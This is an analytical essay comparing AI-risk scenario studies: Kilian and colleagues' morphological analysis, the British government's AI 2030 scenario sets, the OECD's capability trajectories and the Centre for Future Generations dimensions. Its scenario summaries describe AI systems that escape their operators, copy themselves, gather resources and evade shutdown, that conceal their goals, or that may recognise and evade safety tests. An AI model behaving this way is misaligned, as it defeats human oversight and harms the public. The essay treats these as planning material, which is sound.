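Kilian and colleagues could have made these judgements themselves, but the only inconsistent pairs they describe are duplicates, in which a condition is paired with itself. They don't name any excluded pair of conditions from different dimensions or give reasons for any exclusion. Ritchey's standard calls for a written reason for every exclusion, and by that standard this is hardly a consistency assessment. Kilian had about six months for the project, though, and he replied to a comment on his appeal that another round might include a workshop, which would have been a good place to judge the pairs.

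The number of pairs is also puzzling. The paper reports 1,120 pairs after removing redundant and inconsistent ones, but 46 conditions make only 46 × 45 ÷ 2 = 1,035 pairs. Of these, 54 join two conditions from the same dimension (six in each of the four dimensions with four conditions, and three in each of the other ten). That leaves 981 pairs across dimensions, and a consistency assessment should reduce this number. Even the paper's own count of 47 conditions would give only 1,081 pairs, including those from the same dimension.

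The appendix lists three more "superintelligence scenarios" outside the 14 dimensions. In one, the internet has become intelligent without anyone recognising it. In another, millions of independent agents spread through networked sensors and machines. In the last, narrow AI systems combine into a single superintelligence. The form included these three for respondents to rate, but the spreadsheet version of *AI Alternative Futures* did not. The study's network table also has three entries labelled as kinds of artificial superintelligence (ASI) that match none of the 46 conditions.

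Counting the extra scenarios as a fifteenth dimension gives 49 conditions and, before any exclusions, 1,119 pairs across dimensions, still one fewer than the authors report. They don't explain their total, so a reader can't reconstruct which pairs went into the four futures.

Ritchey uses pairs of conditions only to filter complete configurations. Kilian and colleagues instead scored and grouped the pairs, so their calculation never tested any of the 15 million configurations as a whole. This is hard to see because they use "scenario pairs" to mean both two conditions and a full set of fourteen.

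### What the correlations measure

The authors next calculated correlations between the ratings. A correlation near 1 means people who rated one item higher than others did also tended to rate the other item higher. A correlation near −1 means they tended to rate it lower, and one near zero means there was neither tendency.

To correlate whole dimensions, they first averaged the ratings of all the conditions in each. The highest correlation, 0.994, was between dominant risk class and technical safety risk. Race dynamics and timeline each correlated at 0.993 with the dimension for who builds the first advanced system. The strongest negative correlation, −0.9, was between accelerants and international governance.

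These dimension averages are hard to interpret. If a respondent's three timeline likelihoods were probabilities for separate periods, they would add up to one and their average would always be a third, leaving nothing to correlate. The averages vary only because people's answers did not add up to one, so they mostly reflect how readily each person ticked "likely". Someone certain that AI will arrive within 20 years can have the same average as someone certain that it will take more than 40. The correlation of 0.993 between timeline and developer is therefore not evidence that early arrival goes with any particular kind of developer, such as companies or governments. For impact, the average is closer to a measure of general alarm.

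Correlations above 0.99 would also be extraordinary between individual people's opinions on different subjects. The authors don't say what their data points were, but for one chart they averaged the responses in bins of ten. If they did the same here, each correlation would rest on about eight points at most, and unrelated ratings would often appear connected.

The correlations between single conditions are easier to interpret. For example, fast takeoff had a strong negative correlation with a timeline of more than 40 years. Kilian and colleagues take such patterns to suggest that a change in one condition could influence another, and that a compute overhang, for instance, might affect the chance of AGI.

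One dimension might depend on another, but correlations between the ratings can't show that it does. Nothing in the definitions prevents a fast takeoff from starting in 2070 after decades of slow progress, though people who thought a fast takeoff likely tended to expect advanced AI soon. They may have shared a general outlook, perhaps from reading the same authors, and that can make opinions correlate even when the events have no effect on each other. A real dependence can also exist without a correlation. If all the respondents believed that a fast takeoff would leave one developer in control, and all gave the same ratings, there would be no variation from which to calculate a correlation.

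Correlated ratings are still useful. Experts sometimes hold two beliefs together because they know of a mechanism that connects them, so researchers can use strong correlations to decide which mechanisms to ask about.

### Networks, communities and cliques

The authors turned the correlations into a network in which each condition was a point, and a line joined two points if their correlation was above a threshold (0.6 for the main graph of conditions). The graph had two dense clusters, linked by four conditions: failures, goal alignment, inner alignment and the 20-to-40-year timeline. These had high betweenness centrality, meaning that many of the shortest routes between other points ran through them. The authors find this intuitive, because technical risk is central to AI safety. But a route in this graph only links conditions with similar ratings, so it isn't evidence that solving goal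 alignment would stop the conditions in one cluster from leading to those in the other.

They then used the greedy modularity method to look for communities. The usual form of the algorithm starts with each point in its own group. It repeatedly merges the two groups whose merger most increases the number of links inside groups, relative to the number expected by chance, and stops when no merger would increase it further.

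The result was two communities. One included fast takeoff, centralised diffusion, AGI, a timeline under 20 years, an arms race, influence-seeking and weak governance. The other included cooperation, strong governance, a timeline over 40 years, and both decentralised and multipolar diffusion.

This is probably the most informative part of the network analysis, if read as a finding about opinion. Respondents seem to have had one picture of AI going badly and another of it going well, and most conditions belonged to one or the other. Consistent with this, the analysis put Asia-Pacific in the community with the arms race, and the United States and Western Europe in the one with cooperation and strong governance. The sample was heavily Western, and experts recruited in Beijing might have divided the regions differently.

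Within the communities, the paper looks for cliques, which are sets of points that are all directly linked to each other. A clique is maximal if no other point can join it. The paper reports 14 cliques and 18 maximal ones, which is impossible under the usual definitions because every maximal clique is also a clique, so it seems to use the terms differently. This makes little difference to the futures, because the grouping step, as described, uses the averaged impacts and likelihoods, not the network.

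### Four groups from two numbers

The k-means algorithm sorted the pairs into k groups, where k is a number the analyst chooses. With k set to four, it places four centres among the data points and assigns each point to the nearest one. It then moves each centre to the average position of its points, reassigns the points, and repeats until the groups stop changing. Kilian and colleagues mention anything from two to ten groups as reasonable, and k-means will return four groups even if the data don't naturally form four.

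The algorithm also used only two numbers for each pair of conditions, average impact and average likelihood, and did not account for what the conditions meant. Fast takeoff with a timeline over 40 years scores 0.61 for impact and 0.44 for likelihood, while a timeline under 20 years with decentralised diffusion scores 0.59 and 0.46. These scores are so close that k-means would almost certainly put the two pairs in the same group, even though advanced AI arrives after 2062 in the first and before 2040 in the second.

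The paper used morphological analysis to get beyond the usual grid with two axes and four scenarios. But it clustered on two variables, impact and likelihood, and set the number of groups at four, so the result was quite close to that grid.

### The four futures

Finally, the authors matched each condition to one of the four groups according to its highest score and wrote a story for each group.

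| Future | Main conditions | Main danger | State of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing Act | Low capability; slow takeoff; decentralised; isolation; over 40 years | Misuse, especially cyber-attacks | Weak systems are manageable, but states cooperate little |
| Accelerating Change | Moderate capability; competitive takeoff; multipolar; monopolisation; 20 to 40 years | Structural harm | Safety standards improve, but institutions can't keep up |
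| Shadow Intelligent Networks | AI ecology; hybrid paradigm; monopolisation; 20 to 40 years | Failed goal alignment across many agents | Networks of agents may organise themselves and run away |
| Emergence | AGI; fast takeoff; centralised; arms race; under 20 years | System failures, inner misalignment and power-seeking | One company or government programme has the system and may lose control of it |

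In *Balancing Act*, countries turn inward after the COVID-19 pandemic and the large technology companies lose their lead. Scattered conflicts break out, with increasingly complex cyber-attacks. An individual or a small group finds a new approach to AI, possibly through quantum machine learning, that will take decades to develop. The authors prefer this future to the other three. People keep control of its AI systems, mainly because the systems are weak, but the isolated states have little influence over what comes next.

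*Accelerating Change* is their middle-of-the-road future. Technology companies take over one industry after another and replace the nation state as the dominant power. The trigger is embodiment, and governance improves despite the geopolitical tension, a combination the authors find less intuitive. The takeoff is uncontrolled in their summary of the futures but competitive in the full description. The difference matters because governments would foresee a competitive takeoff but not an uncontrolled one.

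*Shadow Intelligent Networks* has the most problems. In this future, researchers discover that machines communicating across networks can develop general abilities that none of them has alone. The authors describe the systems as low in capability, although an AI ecology is by definition at least as capable as people. They give this future both widely distributed and multipolar diffusion, which are alternatives within one dimension, and add monopolisation by a few companies. They also call its impact low, although its main danger, failed goal alignment, has an impact rating of 0.70.

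*Emergence* takes place in an East or South Asian power during an arms race. Governments treat AI as a strategic asset, and some leading companies work with the military or are nationalized. Current methods keep improving until developers exploit a compute overhang and the system's abilities jump. This future is the most internally consistent of the four, probably because its conditions come from the classic argument about rapid self-improvement.

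### Worlds or a sorted list

Kilian and colleagues write that the clustering separated the condition values by score, from lowest to highest. The published impact ratings show how closely three of the futures follow that order in the dimensions the authors consider central.

| Dimension | Balancing Act | Accelerating Change | Emergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeoff | Slow, 0.20 | Moderate competitive, 0.50 | Fast, 0.88 |
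| Diffusion | Decentralised, 0.40 | Multipolar, 0.56 | Centralised, 0.75 |
| Timeline | Over 40 years, 0.34 | 20 to 40 years, 0.59 | Under 20 years, 0.78 |

Ranking the conditions in each dimension by hand from least to most harmful, then assigning them to the futures in that order, gives the same result except in race dynamics. Cooperation has the lowest impact rating in that dimension, 0.13, so a strict sort would put it in *Balancing Act*, which has isolation instead. Impact alone therefore explains most of the differences between these futures, but not every assignment.

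Sorting the conditions can produce a believable world if harmful conditions tend to occur together, and some of them may. But the procedure doesn't check whether they do. It also leaves out worlds that combine dangerous and reassuring conditions, such as a fast takeoff under a strong international agreement, which a government would want to think through.

None of the four futures includes cooperation between countries. Respondents considered it the safest condition in its dimension and rated it slightly more likely (0.37) than slow takeoff (0.33), which was included in a future. An official looking for a good outcome to work towards would find only *Balancing Act*, where AI is weak and countries have stopped cooperating.

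The sort also makes it hard to study differential risk. Respondents' ratings imply that *Emergence* is far more dangerous than *Balancing Act*, but the two futures differ in takeoff, diffusion, timeline, capability, race dynamics and region. Comparing them therefore can't show how much of the danger would disappear if governments slowed the takeoff and changed nothing else.

The descriptions also attribute judgements about whole scenarios to participants, who had rated only the separate conditions. According to the descriptions, participants ranked *Shadow Intelligent Networks* between somewhat and very likely, and *Emergence* scored as somewhat unlikely. A person could consider every condition of *Emergence* fairly likely and still think the whole story far-fetched.

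### Exploring without predicting

The authors usually defend the scenarios as exploration rather than prediction. Kilian wrote in *Scenario Mapping Advanced AI Risk* that he wanted to cover a broad range of possibilities, some speculative, and find combinations others had missed. The published study likewise calls forecasts of specific trajectories untenable and recommends understanding the broad outlines instead.

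This is a good answer to the objection that 0.53 is the wrong probability for AGI with a competitive takeoff, but not to the other objections. An exploratory scenario still has to be possible, so the contradictions in *Shadow Intelligent Networks* count against it even if nobody is predicting it. The authors also rely on likelihoods in some places, such as when they call *Emergence* less likely than the other three futures. If they only wanted to explore, they could have left the likelihoods out of the grouping, as morphological analysts usually do.

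Much of the study doesn't depend on the averages. The fourteen dimensions are still a useful checklist. The comparisons of impact within a dimension and the finding of high concern about an arms race and influence-seeking also hold, subject to the survey's limitations. The two communities are decent evidence of how people in the field grouped their expectations in 2022.

The four stories can serve as prompts for planning. Kilian had tentatively planned 129 indicators for monitoring which conditions were coming about. An intelligence analyst could list early signs of *Emergence*, such as a government taking over a leading laboratory, without giving the story any probability. But the study can't give the analyst a likelihood for any pair of conditions or any future, or evidence that one condition brings about another. It also doesn't establish its claim that the four futures "span the universe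 of plausible futures".

There seems to be no published reply that tests the calculation. Kilian went on to work on structural risk at the Transformative Futures Institute. *Beyond Accidents and Misuse* (Kilian, 2024) uses research on complex systems to examine how the rapid spread of AI through society could produce system-wide effects, beyond malicious use and the failure of particular machines. It continues the theme of *Accelerating Change*. Averaging handles structural risk worst, because the harm comes from the way conditions act on each other.

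## The scenario sets of the British government and the OECD

Kilian left a workshop, where experts could judge combinations of conditions together, for a possible later round. The British government held such workshops a year later. The Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) drew on more than 70 experts from companies, universities and government departments, who attended workshops and reviewed drafts. The office, which advises ministers on science, prepared the scenarios quickly for the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted in November 2023, but didn't publish them until April 2025 and revised them in June 2026. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, published a simpler set in February 2026 that deals only with what AI can do.

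### From 32 combinations to five scenarios

The office started with 27 uncertain factors, grouped them into five dimensions, and gave each dimension two extreme but plausible conditions for 2030.

| Dimension | One extreme | The other extreme |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Gradual improvement, with people overseeing the systems | Early AGI that improves itself and sets its own goals |
| Ownership, access and constraints | Large technology companies control the systems | Start-ups and open-source developers have them too |
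| Safety | Safety methods are reliable and keep pace | Safety methods fall behind, and AI runs some critical systems anyway |
| Level and distribution of use | AI is part of many daily activities | AI is less common, and the public dislikes it |
| Geopolitical context | Countries share resources and align their rules | Countries go their own way, with more conflict and disrupted supply chains |

Five dimensions with two extremes each make 2⁵ = 32 configurations. The office compared each extreme with the extremes of the other dimensions and removed the combinations that seemed particularly implausible or incoherent. This took 40 comparisons, more than there were configurations, but it made experts discuss which extremes belonged together.

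Thirteen of the 32 configurations remained. Reducing the set that far requires excluding at least four pairs, so a few judgements could have decided which futures anyone went on to consider. The office published the pairings that experts found most coherent, such as high use with strong safety, but the exclusions and the reasons for them would be more helpful to a critic.

Finally, experts voted for a set of five scenarios that were diverse and interesting enough to be useful. This gave the office a rule for choosing among the remaining scenarios, which morphological analysis lacks. But a future can be interesting because it is strange, so the vote did not measure likelihood. The office also deliberately left out largely benign futures, because most of the experts thought that reaching one would require new policies. Because of this selection, the five scenarios are not evidence that AI will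 probably go badly.

| Scenario | Capability | Access | Safety | Use | Cooperation | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | 5 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 1 | Open-source developers combine narrow systems into autonomous agents, and accidents and attacks follow |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | 4 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 | Companies automate jobs with capable narrow systems, and the public turns against them |
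| AI "Wild West" | 3 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 2 | Many moderately capable systems, some from authoritarian states, make fraud and cyber-attacks easier |
| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | 5 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 2 | A company launches a system it calls AGI, which passes the agreed checks but might be able to evade them |
| AI Disappoints | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 3 | Systems remain unreliable, and investors move to fusion energy and quantum computing |

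The scores run from 1 to 5, but the pairwise check used only the extremes. The office called the extremes an unrealistic simplification and restored the detail when it wrote the stories. As a result, *AI "Wild West"*, which scores 3 for both capability and use, doesn't match any of the 32 configurations, and the check didn't cover its middle values.

The scenario *AI Disrupts the Workforce* combines the highest safety score with the lowest cooperation score, even though experts thought low cooperation went most naturally with poor safety. Including it was reasonable because safe systems are possible, though unexpected, when cooperation is low.

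### What 32 members of the public thought

The office also commissioned a research company, Thinks, to find out how the public felt about the five futures. Thinks recruited 32 people in three places, with different backgrounds and opinions on AI. Each attended two workshops, one in person and one online.

The participants agreed that safety mattered more than capability or wide use. They would accept less capable AI if it was safer, as long as it still brought real benefits, and they wanted safety measures to come before new capabilities. They found *Unpredictable Advanced AI* largely plausible, and some felt it was already starting to happen. Their worries included mass unemployment, crime, and the loss of skills and social contact. They held government and regulators responsible for keeping AI safe and protecting jobs.

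These opinions come from 32 people who had just read five scenarios in which things went wrong. The organisers warned them that the scenarios left out new regulation and that better futures were possible. The office accepts that the design probably made risks easier to discuss than opportunities, but it also found that participants were more worried than excited before they saw the scenarios. The exercise is good evidence of what people might say when they think about AI for a few hours, but the group was too small to show how common these views are in Britain.

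### The revision of June 2026

The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) has the same target year as the first set. The office worked on it with the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models. Thirteen departments and public bodies contributed to the workshops.

The revision has six dimensions instead of five because the office separated labour displacement from adoption. This was a clear improvement. A law firm where every solicitor uses AI and one that has dismissed half its solicitors both have high adoption, but only the second has displaced anyone. The office also moved shortages of data and computing power from the access dimension to capability.

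The office lists the change from "safety" to "security" among its adjustments to titles, but the contents changed too. The first set included the level of misuse among the factors under "use". The new security dimension has four parts: alignment, control, interpretability (how well people can understand a system's reasoning) and malicious use.

| Scenario | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement | Cooperation | Closest scenario of 2023 |
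|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 | AI Disappoints |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | AI "Wild West" |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 | None |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 | AI Disrupts the Workforce |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 | Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge |

A high score means better protection in the security column but more people out of work in the labour column, so a row's total is meaningless.

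The ends of each scale are the lowest and highest outcomes that the office considers plausible for 2030. A 1 for capability still means systems much more capable than those of 2026, a 1 for adoption still means widespread use, and a 5 for security still allows some malicious use. Comparing these scores with those of the first set can therefore be misleading. The office lowered the capability score from 3 to 1 when it turned *AI "Wild West"* into *Open Frontier*, to show that progress had slowed. But the systems in *Open Frontier* write nearly all code and outperform experts in cybersecurity, whereas those in *AI Disappoints*, which scored 1 for capability in the first set, struggled with multi-step tasks.

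An annex lists the main changes from the first set. It explains why adoption rose from 3 to 5 in *Transformation Economy* (many firms have to use AI before it can displace workers on a large scale) but omits the falls in capability, from 4 to 3, and in safety, from 5 to 4. It also gives *Slow Burn* an access score of 2, while the scenario itself has a 3. The table above uses the scores in the scenarios. The office says it used the same method as before but doesn't say how many combinations it considered or kept this time. Six dimensions with two extremes each would produce 64 combinations.

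The capability scores depend on what counts as the current trend, because the office defines its three levels as a slowdown, a continuation and a rapid acceleration of that trend. The office cites two different rates. Its introduction uses measurements by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. METR found that the length of software tasks the best models could complete about half the time rose from roughly 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. This 180-fold increase in 23 months amounts to a doubling about every three months. An annex gives a doubling time of about seven months.

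Even at the slower rate, 12 hours would grow to a working month of 160 hours by the spring of 2028. The Government Office for Science's middle level describes systems that complete tasks of a month or longer by 2030, so it may be cautious for software. The office warns that these measurements don't carry over to messier kinds of work. Succeeding half the time is also a low standard for a month-long project.

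The revision also dropped a combination worth keeping, the highest capability with the widest access, which had appeared in *Unpredictable Advanced AI*. The office merged that scenario into *Take-Off* because both dealt with misaligned systems, but in *Take-Off* a partnership between the American government and leading companies controls access, and notable developers have stopped releasing open-weight models. Wide access now appears only in *Open Frontier*, where progress has slowed.

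The office reasons that few companies can build the most capable systems because they require so much money and computing power. This is a fair argument about who will build them first. But by the office's own evidence, an open-weight model matches a closed one after about three months, a delay it considers almost irrelevant to how society uses AI. If that gap lasted while capabilities kept rising, it would lead to the scenario the office removed, so a department concerned with terrorism should probably restore it.

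### Equal capability, unequal harm

*Slow Burn* and *Open Frontier* have almost the same AI systems, but the second is much more dangerous. In *Slow Burn*, agents sometimes delete emails or documents, and cyber-attacks are common, but defenders mostly keep up. In *Open Frontier*, criminals and states run automated cyber campaigns that last for weeks. Operators occasionally lose control of systems, which then copy themselves in large numbers, gather resources and evade shutdown.

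This helps correct the idea that danger depends only on how capable AI becomes. But it doesn't show what causes the difference in danger, because all five other dimensions change too. From *Slow Burn* to *Open Frontier*, access rises from 3 to 5, adoption from 1 to 3 and labour displacement from 1 to 3, while security falls from 4 to 2 and cooperation from 3 to 2.

Open-weight models are the most obvious explanation for the difference in risk between *Open Frontier* and *Slow Burn*. The office points out that anyone can retrain them to remove their safeguards and that authorities find them harder to monitor, but also that outsiders can test and study them more easily, which helps safety. Conflict is another possible explanation. Progress slows in *Open Frontier* because a geopolitical conflict disrupts the supply of computing power, whereas in *Slow Burn* the main problems include the limits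 of current methods and a lack of good data. States in conflict would have more reason to attack each other's networks whether or not the best models were free to download. To find out how much open access changes the risk, a department would have to write another version of *Slow Burn* with access at 5 and everything else unchanged.

The other pair with equal capability, *Augmented Growth* and *Transformation Economy*, differs mainly in economic harm. In both, AI can do most of a remote employee's work. In *Augmented Growth*, most firms use it to produce more, people still review its work, unemployment is stable and real wages rise. In *Transformation Economy*, firms use it to replace staff, only half of those who lose their jobs find new ones, and unemployment reaches recession levels. British growth suffers because people have less to spend and much of the profit goes to foreign companies.

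Here too, five dimensions change. Access falls from 3 to 1, as two American companies take nearly the whole market, and cooperation falls from 5 to 1. Adoption rises from 4 to 5, labour displacement rises from 2 to 4, and security falls from 5 to 4. The stories also include other possible causes that aren't scored. In *Augmented Growth*, law and custom keep people involved, and a shortage of computing power limits how much firms can automate. In *Transformation Economy*, computing power is more plentiful and the systems are much cheaper to run. The Treasury therefore can't use the contrast to determine whether breaking up a duopoly would save jobs.

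A more basic problem with reading risk from these scores is that the office chose part of the harm in advance. Labour displacement is one of the main harms in *Transformation Economy*, and it is also one of the dimensions the office used to build the scenario. Security is another of these dimensions, and its lowest score means by definition that malfunctions and malicious use are severe and widespread. Choosing harms in advance is acceptable in a tool for imagining consequences, but the harm in a scenario is then not evidence that the other dimensions cause it.

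*Transformation Economy* and *Take-Off* are the closest of the ten possible pairs if one simply adds up the differences between their scores. Both score 1 on cooperation, and they differ by one point each on access, adoption and labour displacement. The large differences are in capability, which rises from 3 to 5, and security, which falls from 4 to 1.

*Take-Off* and *Transformation Economy* both have the lowest score for cooperation, but only *Take-Off* is insecure. In *Take-Off*, people dismiss warnings about the leading system because they are afraid of falling behind China. One possible explanation for the difference is that the less capable systems in *Transformation Economy* are easier to keep safe. Another is that the same score covers two different situations. *Take-Off* has an arms race as tense as the Cold War, while the cooperation problems in *Transformation Economy* are mostly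 trade imbalances and dependence on foreign technology. These problems fit poorly with the office's definition of a 1, which involves rivalry over militarised AI and open conflict.

### Two questions in one security score

The security score in the British set covers both whether AI systems act as intended and stay under human control, and how well defenders cope with people who use AI to do harm. Control therefore has no dimension of its own, although the descriptions of the five scenarios show that control and defence against misuse do not always go together.

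| Scenario | Security | Do systems act as intended? | Are malicious users held off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Augmented Growth | 5 | Generally, and developers can partly verify their reasoning | Defensive AI stops most large-scale threats |
| Slow Burn | 4 | Not always, and outsiders can hijack agents | Defences generally keep pace |
| Transformation Economy | 4 | Generally, and developers can partly verify their reasoning | Serious incidents continue, with help from open-weight models |
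| Open Frontier | 2 | There has been progress, but some systems escape their operators | Attackers generally outpace defenders |
| Take-Off | 1 | No, the leading system conceals its goals and runs critical systems | Safeguards on the leading systems resist tampering, but misuse could be severe |

*Slow Burn* and *Transformation Economy* both score 4, for nearly opposite reasons. In *Slow Burn*, defences against attackers are good but the systems are somewhat unreliable. In *Transformation Economy*, the systems mostly do what their operators want, but some operators are criminals. A government preparing for *Slow Burn* would want standards for reliable agents, while one preparing for *Transformation Economy* would spend more on policing and protecting networks. Better alignment would help little in the second scenario, because even a perfectly obedient system would carry out a criminal's instructions.

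One reason to keep the two questions together is that a minister who has to protect a power station cares that an AI system might shut it down, whether the system acts on its own or on somebody's orders, and many defences work against both. Participants in the public workshops received a similar definition, in which safety meant how likely a system was to make mistakes or be misused. But a combined score is little help in deciding which safeguards to pay for, and two separate scores would fit on the same chart.

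The labour displacement dimension also covers part of control. In *Transformation Economy*, people keep final approval over major decisions, but they overrule the AI less and less, and their influence gradually fades. This does not lower the security score, because the systems are doing what people asked. The adoption dimension matters too, because it includes how much access and autonomy organisations choose to give their systems. Comparing the scenarios for controllability therefore requires at least these three dimensions.

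The scores for *Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge* and *Take-Off* show how much a score can depend on who is judging. In the earlier scenario, the system passed its safety checks, but evaluators couldn't tell whether it was safe or had recognised that they were testing it. The office gave this a 4. In *Take-Off*, the reader learns that the system has hidden goals, and the score is 1. The people in the scenario don't know this. They see incidents that look isolated and repairs that seem to work, so an official among them might well give it a 4 too.

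The office suggests that departments use the scenarios for early warning, by asking what they could measure to tell which one is approaching. Unemployment and the number of leading companies are fairly easy to observe. The security score in *Take-Off* is hard to observe by design. The best clue is probably interpretability, because developers can verify the systems' reasoning to some extent in *Transformation Economy* but can't in *Take-Off*.

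### Why Britain does nothing in these futures

Neither set includes new policies from the British government. In the first set, the office called it implausible that ministers would do nothing until 2030, but it left their policies out so that departments could add one and see what changed. If a scenario already contained a successful licensing law, departments couldn't use it to test whether the law was worth having.

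The rule is hard to keep. In *Augmented Growth*, allies "including the EU and Five Eyes nations" have agreed on international safety standards. The Five Eyes are the intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United States and Britain, so Britain has presumably negotiated and signed an agreement. Transformed public services are also hard to imagine without government decisions. A department testing a diplomatic strategy against *Augmented Growth* should therefore first decide how much of that strategy is already built into the scenario.

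Other governments act freely in all five scenarios. This is a realistic assumption for a country that doesn't lead in AI, and it shows how limited Britain's influence over the pathway could be. In *Take-Off*, for example, the American government gives its Five Eyes partners limited access to the best systems several months after getting them itself.

The Government Office for Science also gives no likelihoods for its scenarios. It argues that when even the range of outcomes is unknown, more data or calculation won't remove the uncertainty, and that departments should look for policies that work in several futures. It also says the real future will contain elements of all five scenarios and could move from one to another, which would make a probability for each hard to define. By giving no likelihoods, the office avoids the problem Kilian and colleagues had with likelihoods they could not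 properly combine.

Departments have limited budgets and must decide which dangers to prepare for first. Without likelihoods, they may treat all five scenarios as equally probable, or choose the middle one because it looks moderate. In its key findings, however, the office expects the market for the most advanced AI to remain highly concentrated, which counts against *Open Frontier*. It also expects global competition to continue, which makes the cooperation in *Augmented Growth* less likely. These are implicit judgements about likelihood, and they would be more useful beside the scenarios they affect.

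### Testing a policy

The office recommends three exercises. In backcasting, a department describes the future it wants and works backwards to the steps that would lead there. In stress-testing, it considers where a policy would work or fail in each scenario, and whom it would affect. It can also add a shock, such as the sudden failure of a safety check that everybody trusted, and check whether its plans would still work.

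To see how a stress test works, suppose a department proposes a hypothetical law requiring developers to let British inspectors test their most capable systems before release. The conditions the law would face come from the office's scenarios.

| Scenario | How the law might fare |
|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Slow progress gives inspectors time to learn their job, but there is less harm to prevent |
| Open Frontier | People can modify models after the inspection, and leading Chinese systems largely escape Western rules |
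| Augmented Growth | Inspectors can build on standards that Britain's allies share, though some countries may be cheating |
| Transformation Economy | Britain depends on two American companies and would find it hard to punish a refusal |
| Take-Off | Inspectors get access late, and the system may deceive them |

The law looks good in *Augmented Growth* and manageable in *Slow Burn*. It has problems in the other three scenarios, each for a different reason, so the department would need to make more than one change. It could add checks on how British organisations use AI, which would still work when a model's developer was out of reach. It could also negotiate access with the United States while Britain still had something to offer, and pay for research on detecting deception. The checks would help in at least two scenarios, *Open Frontier* and *Transformation Economy*, and the office advises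 giving priority to actions that help in more than one. The department could plan all this without knowing which scenario is most likely, but it would need to know that to decide how much to spend on each change.

The Department of Health and Social Care carried out a longer exercise. It kept the office's framework but assumed that AI would be highly capable, on the grounds that what matters for health care is how the British system uses AI and whether it benefits. It chose *Augmented Growth*, *Transformation Economy* and *Take-Off*, and extended each further into the future. It then examined what each would mean for the health and care systems, patients, staff and equality. Officials interviewed clinicians, regulators, academics and people from the AI industry about whether the scenarios were believable, analysed the anonymised transcripts for common themes, and refined the scenarios.

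Adapting the dimensions made them more relevant to hospitals. Access, for instance, came to mean whether the health system has the equipment and skills to use AI widely, and which suppliers it would then depend on. But security came to mean whether governance can manage risk without making Britain less competitive, which is quite different from whether people can control the systems.

Leaving out the two scenarios with slower progress was a riskier choice. Both include a fall in the AI market in 2028. In *Slow Burn*, many start-ups also collapse, which would affect a hospital that had bought its software from one of them. *Open Frontier* also includes frequent cyber-attacks on critical infrastructure. A stress test is meant to include futures in which the planners are wrong, even if the department may be right that highly capable AI is coming.

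The Government Office for Science reports that departments across government have used the first set and that it is in regular demand. In its account of the health exercise, the office explains the procedure well but doesn't name a policy that the department changed as a result.

### The OECD's four trajectories

The OECD's paper of February 2026 has a narrower purpose. It describes four trajectories for AI up to 2030, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. It breaks capability into several parts but has no dimensions for who owns the systems, how states behave, or what happens to jobs.

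For this it uses the OECD's AI capability indicators, a set of scales that compare AI with human abilities in nine areas: language; social interaction; problem solving; creativity; metacognition and critical thinking; knowledge, learning and memory; vision; manipulation of objects; and robotic intelligence. Metacognition means monitoring one's own thinking, such as noticing that one doesn't know an answer. Each scale has five levels, and the highest corresponds to the full range of human ability in that area.

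Because AI doesn't improve evenly, separate scales are more informative than a single score. At the British middle level, systems write all code and drive major scientific advances while robots remain uncommon outside industry, and this whole mix is scored as a 3 for capability. On the OECD's scales, the same systems could have a high level for problem solving and a low one for manipulation. A health ministry could infer from those levels that AI might soon help with diagnosis but not with lifting patients out of bed.

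The OECD also covers a world in which progress stalls. The British set leaves this out, because even its lowest score for capability means substantial improvement after 2026. Recent progress makes a stall look unlikely, but a finance ministry deciding whether to subsidise data centres for the next decade would still want to consider it.

Because of this focus, an analyst can't use the OECD's trajectories to compare most of the risks in the British scenarios. *Slow Burn* and *Open Frontier* would both come under slower progress, although operators lose control of rogue systems in only one. *Augmented Growth* and *Transformation Economy* would both come under continued progress, although only one has mass unemployment. The trajectories also can't show whether governments have any influence over the outcome, since governments do not appear in them. An analyst could combine the two approaches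 by taking a detailed capability profile from the OECD and varying access, cooperation and security around it.

The International AI Safety Report 2026, written by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, uses the OECD's trajectories to discuss what AI might be able to do by 2030. The trajectories suit a document intended for many governments because officials in Washington and Beijing can both accept that progress might slow down or accelerate. They would probably object to different parts of a scenario in which America hoards the best systems and China races to catch up.

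## Nine yes-or-no questions behind the Centre for Future Generations scenarios

The OECD's trajectories cover only what AI can do. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) also covers who owns the systems, how states behave and whether anyone stays in control. It presents five scenarios written for the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), each with two endings. The scenarios begin in 2025 and end between 2028 and 2032, apart from one epilogue. They are based on nine dimensions, which CFG turned into yes-or-no questions.

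### From 25 candidates to nine

CFG began with 25 candidate dimensions chosen for decision relevance, meaning that a change in any one of them could alter a major decision, such as where billions in investment go or what an international agreement contains. It then filtered for causal independence, dropping "upstream" candidates, which matter mainly because they affect other dimensions, and "downstream" ones, which mainly follow from others. Its published lists contain only 22 candidates: the nine it kept, ten upstream and three downstream.

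| Dimension | The answer is yes if |
|---|---|
| Economically useful agents | AI agents reliably do well-defined mental tasks of more than five steps that are common in low- to average-paid jobs, and roughly match people on all relevant tests of agents |
| Automated AI research | Agents can make the whole process of AI research and development at least three times faster, whether or not anyone uses them for it |
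| Guardrails against misuse | Safeguards on closed frontier models and biological design tools prevent misuse that would kill over a million people, cause over 100 billion in economic damage (CFG gives no currency) or change election outcomes by over 3% |
| Scalable alignment | Developers know a method that reliably makes AI systems share their goals, even when people can no longer judge the systems' work accurately |
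| Narrow US lead over China | The leading American developer is less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one |
| Clear front-runner | One company, government project or multinational consortium is at least a year ahead of its competitors |
| Powerful open-weight models | Anyone can download at least one model whose training took more than 10²⁷ floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic |
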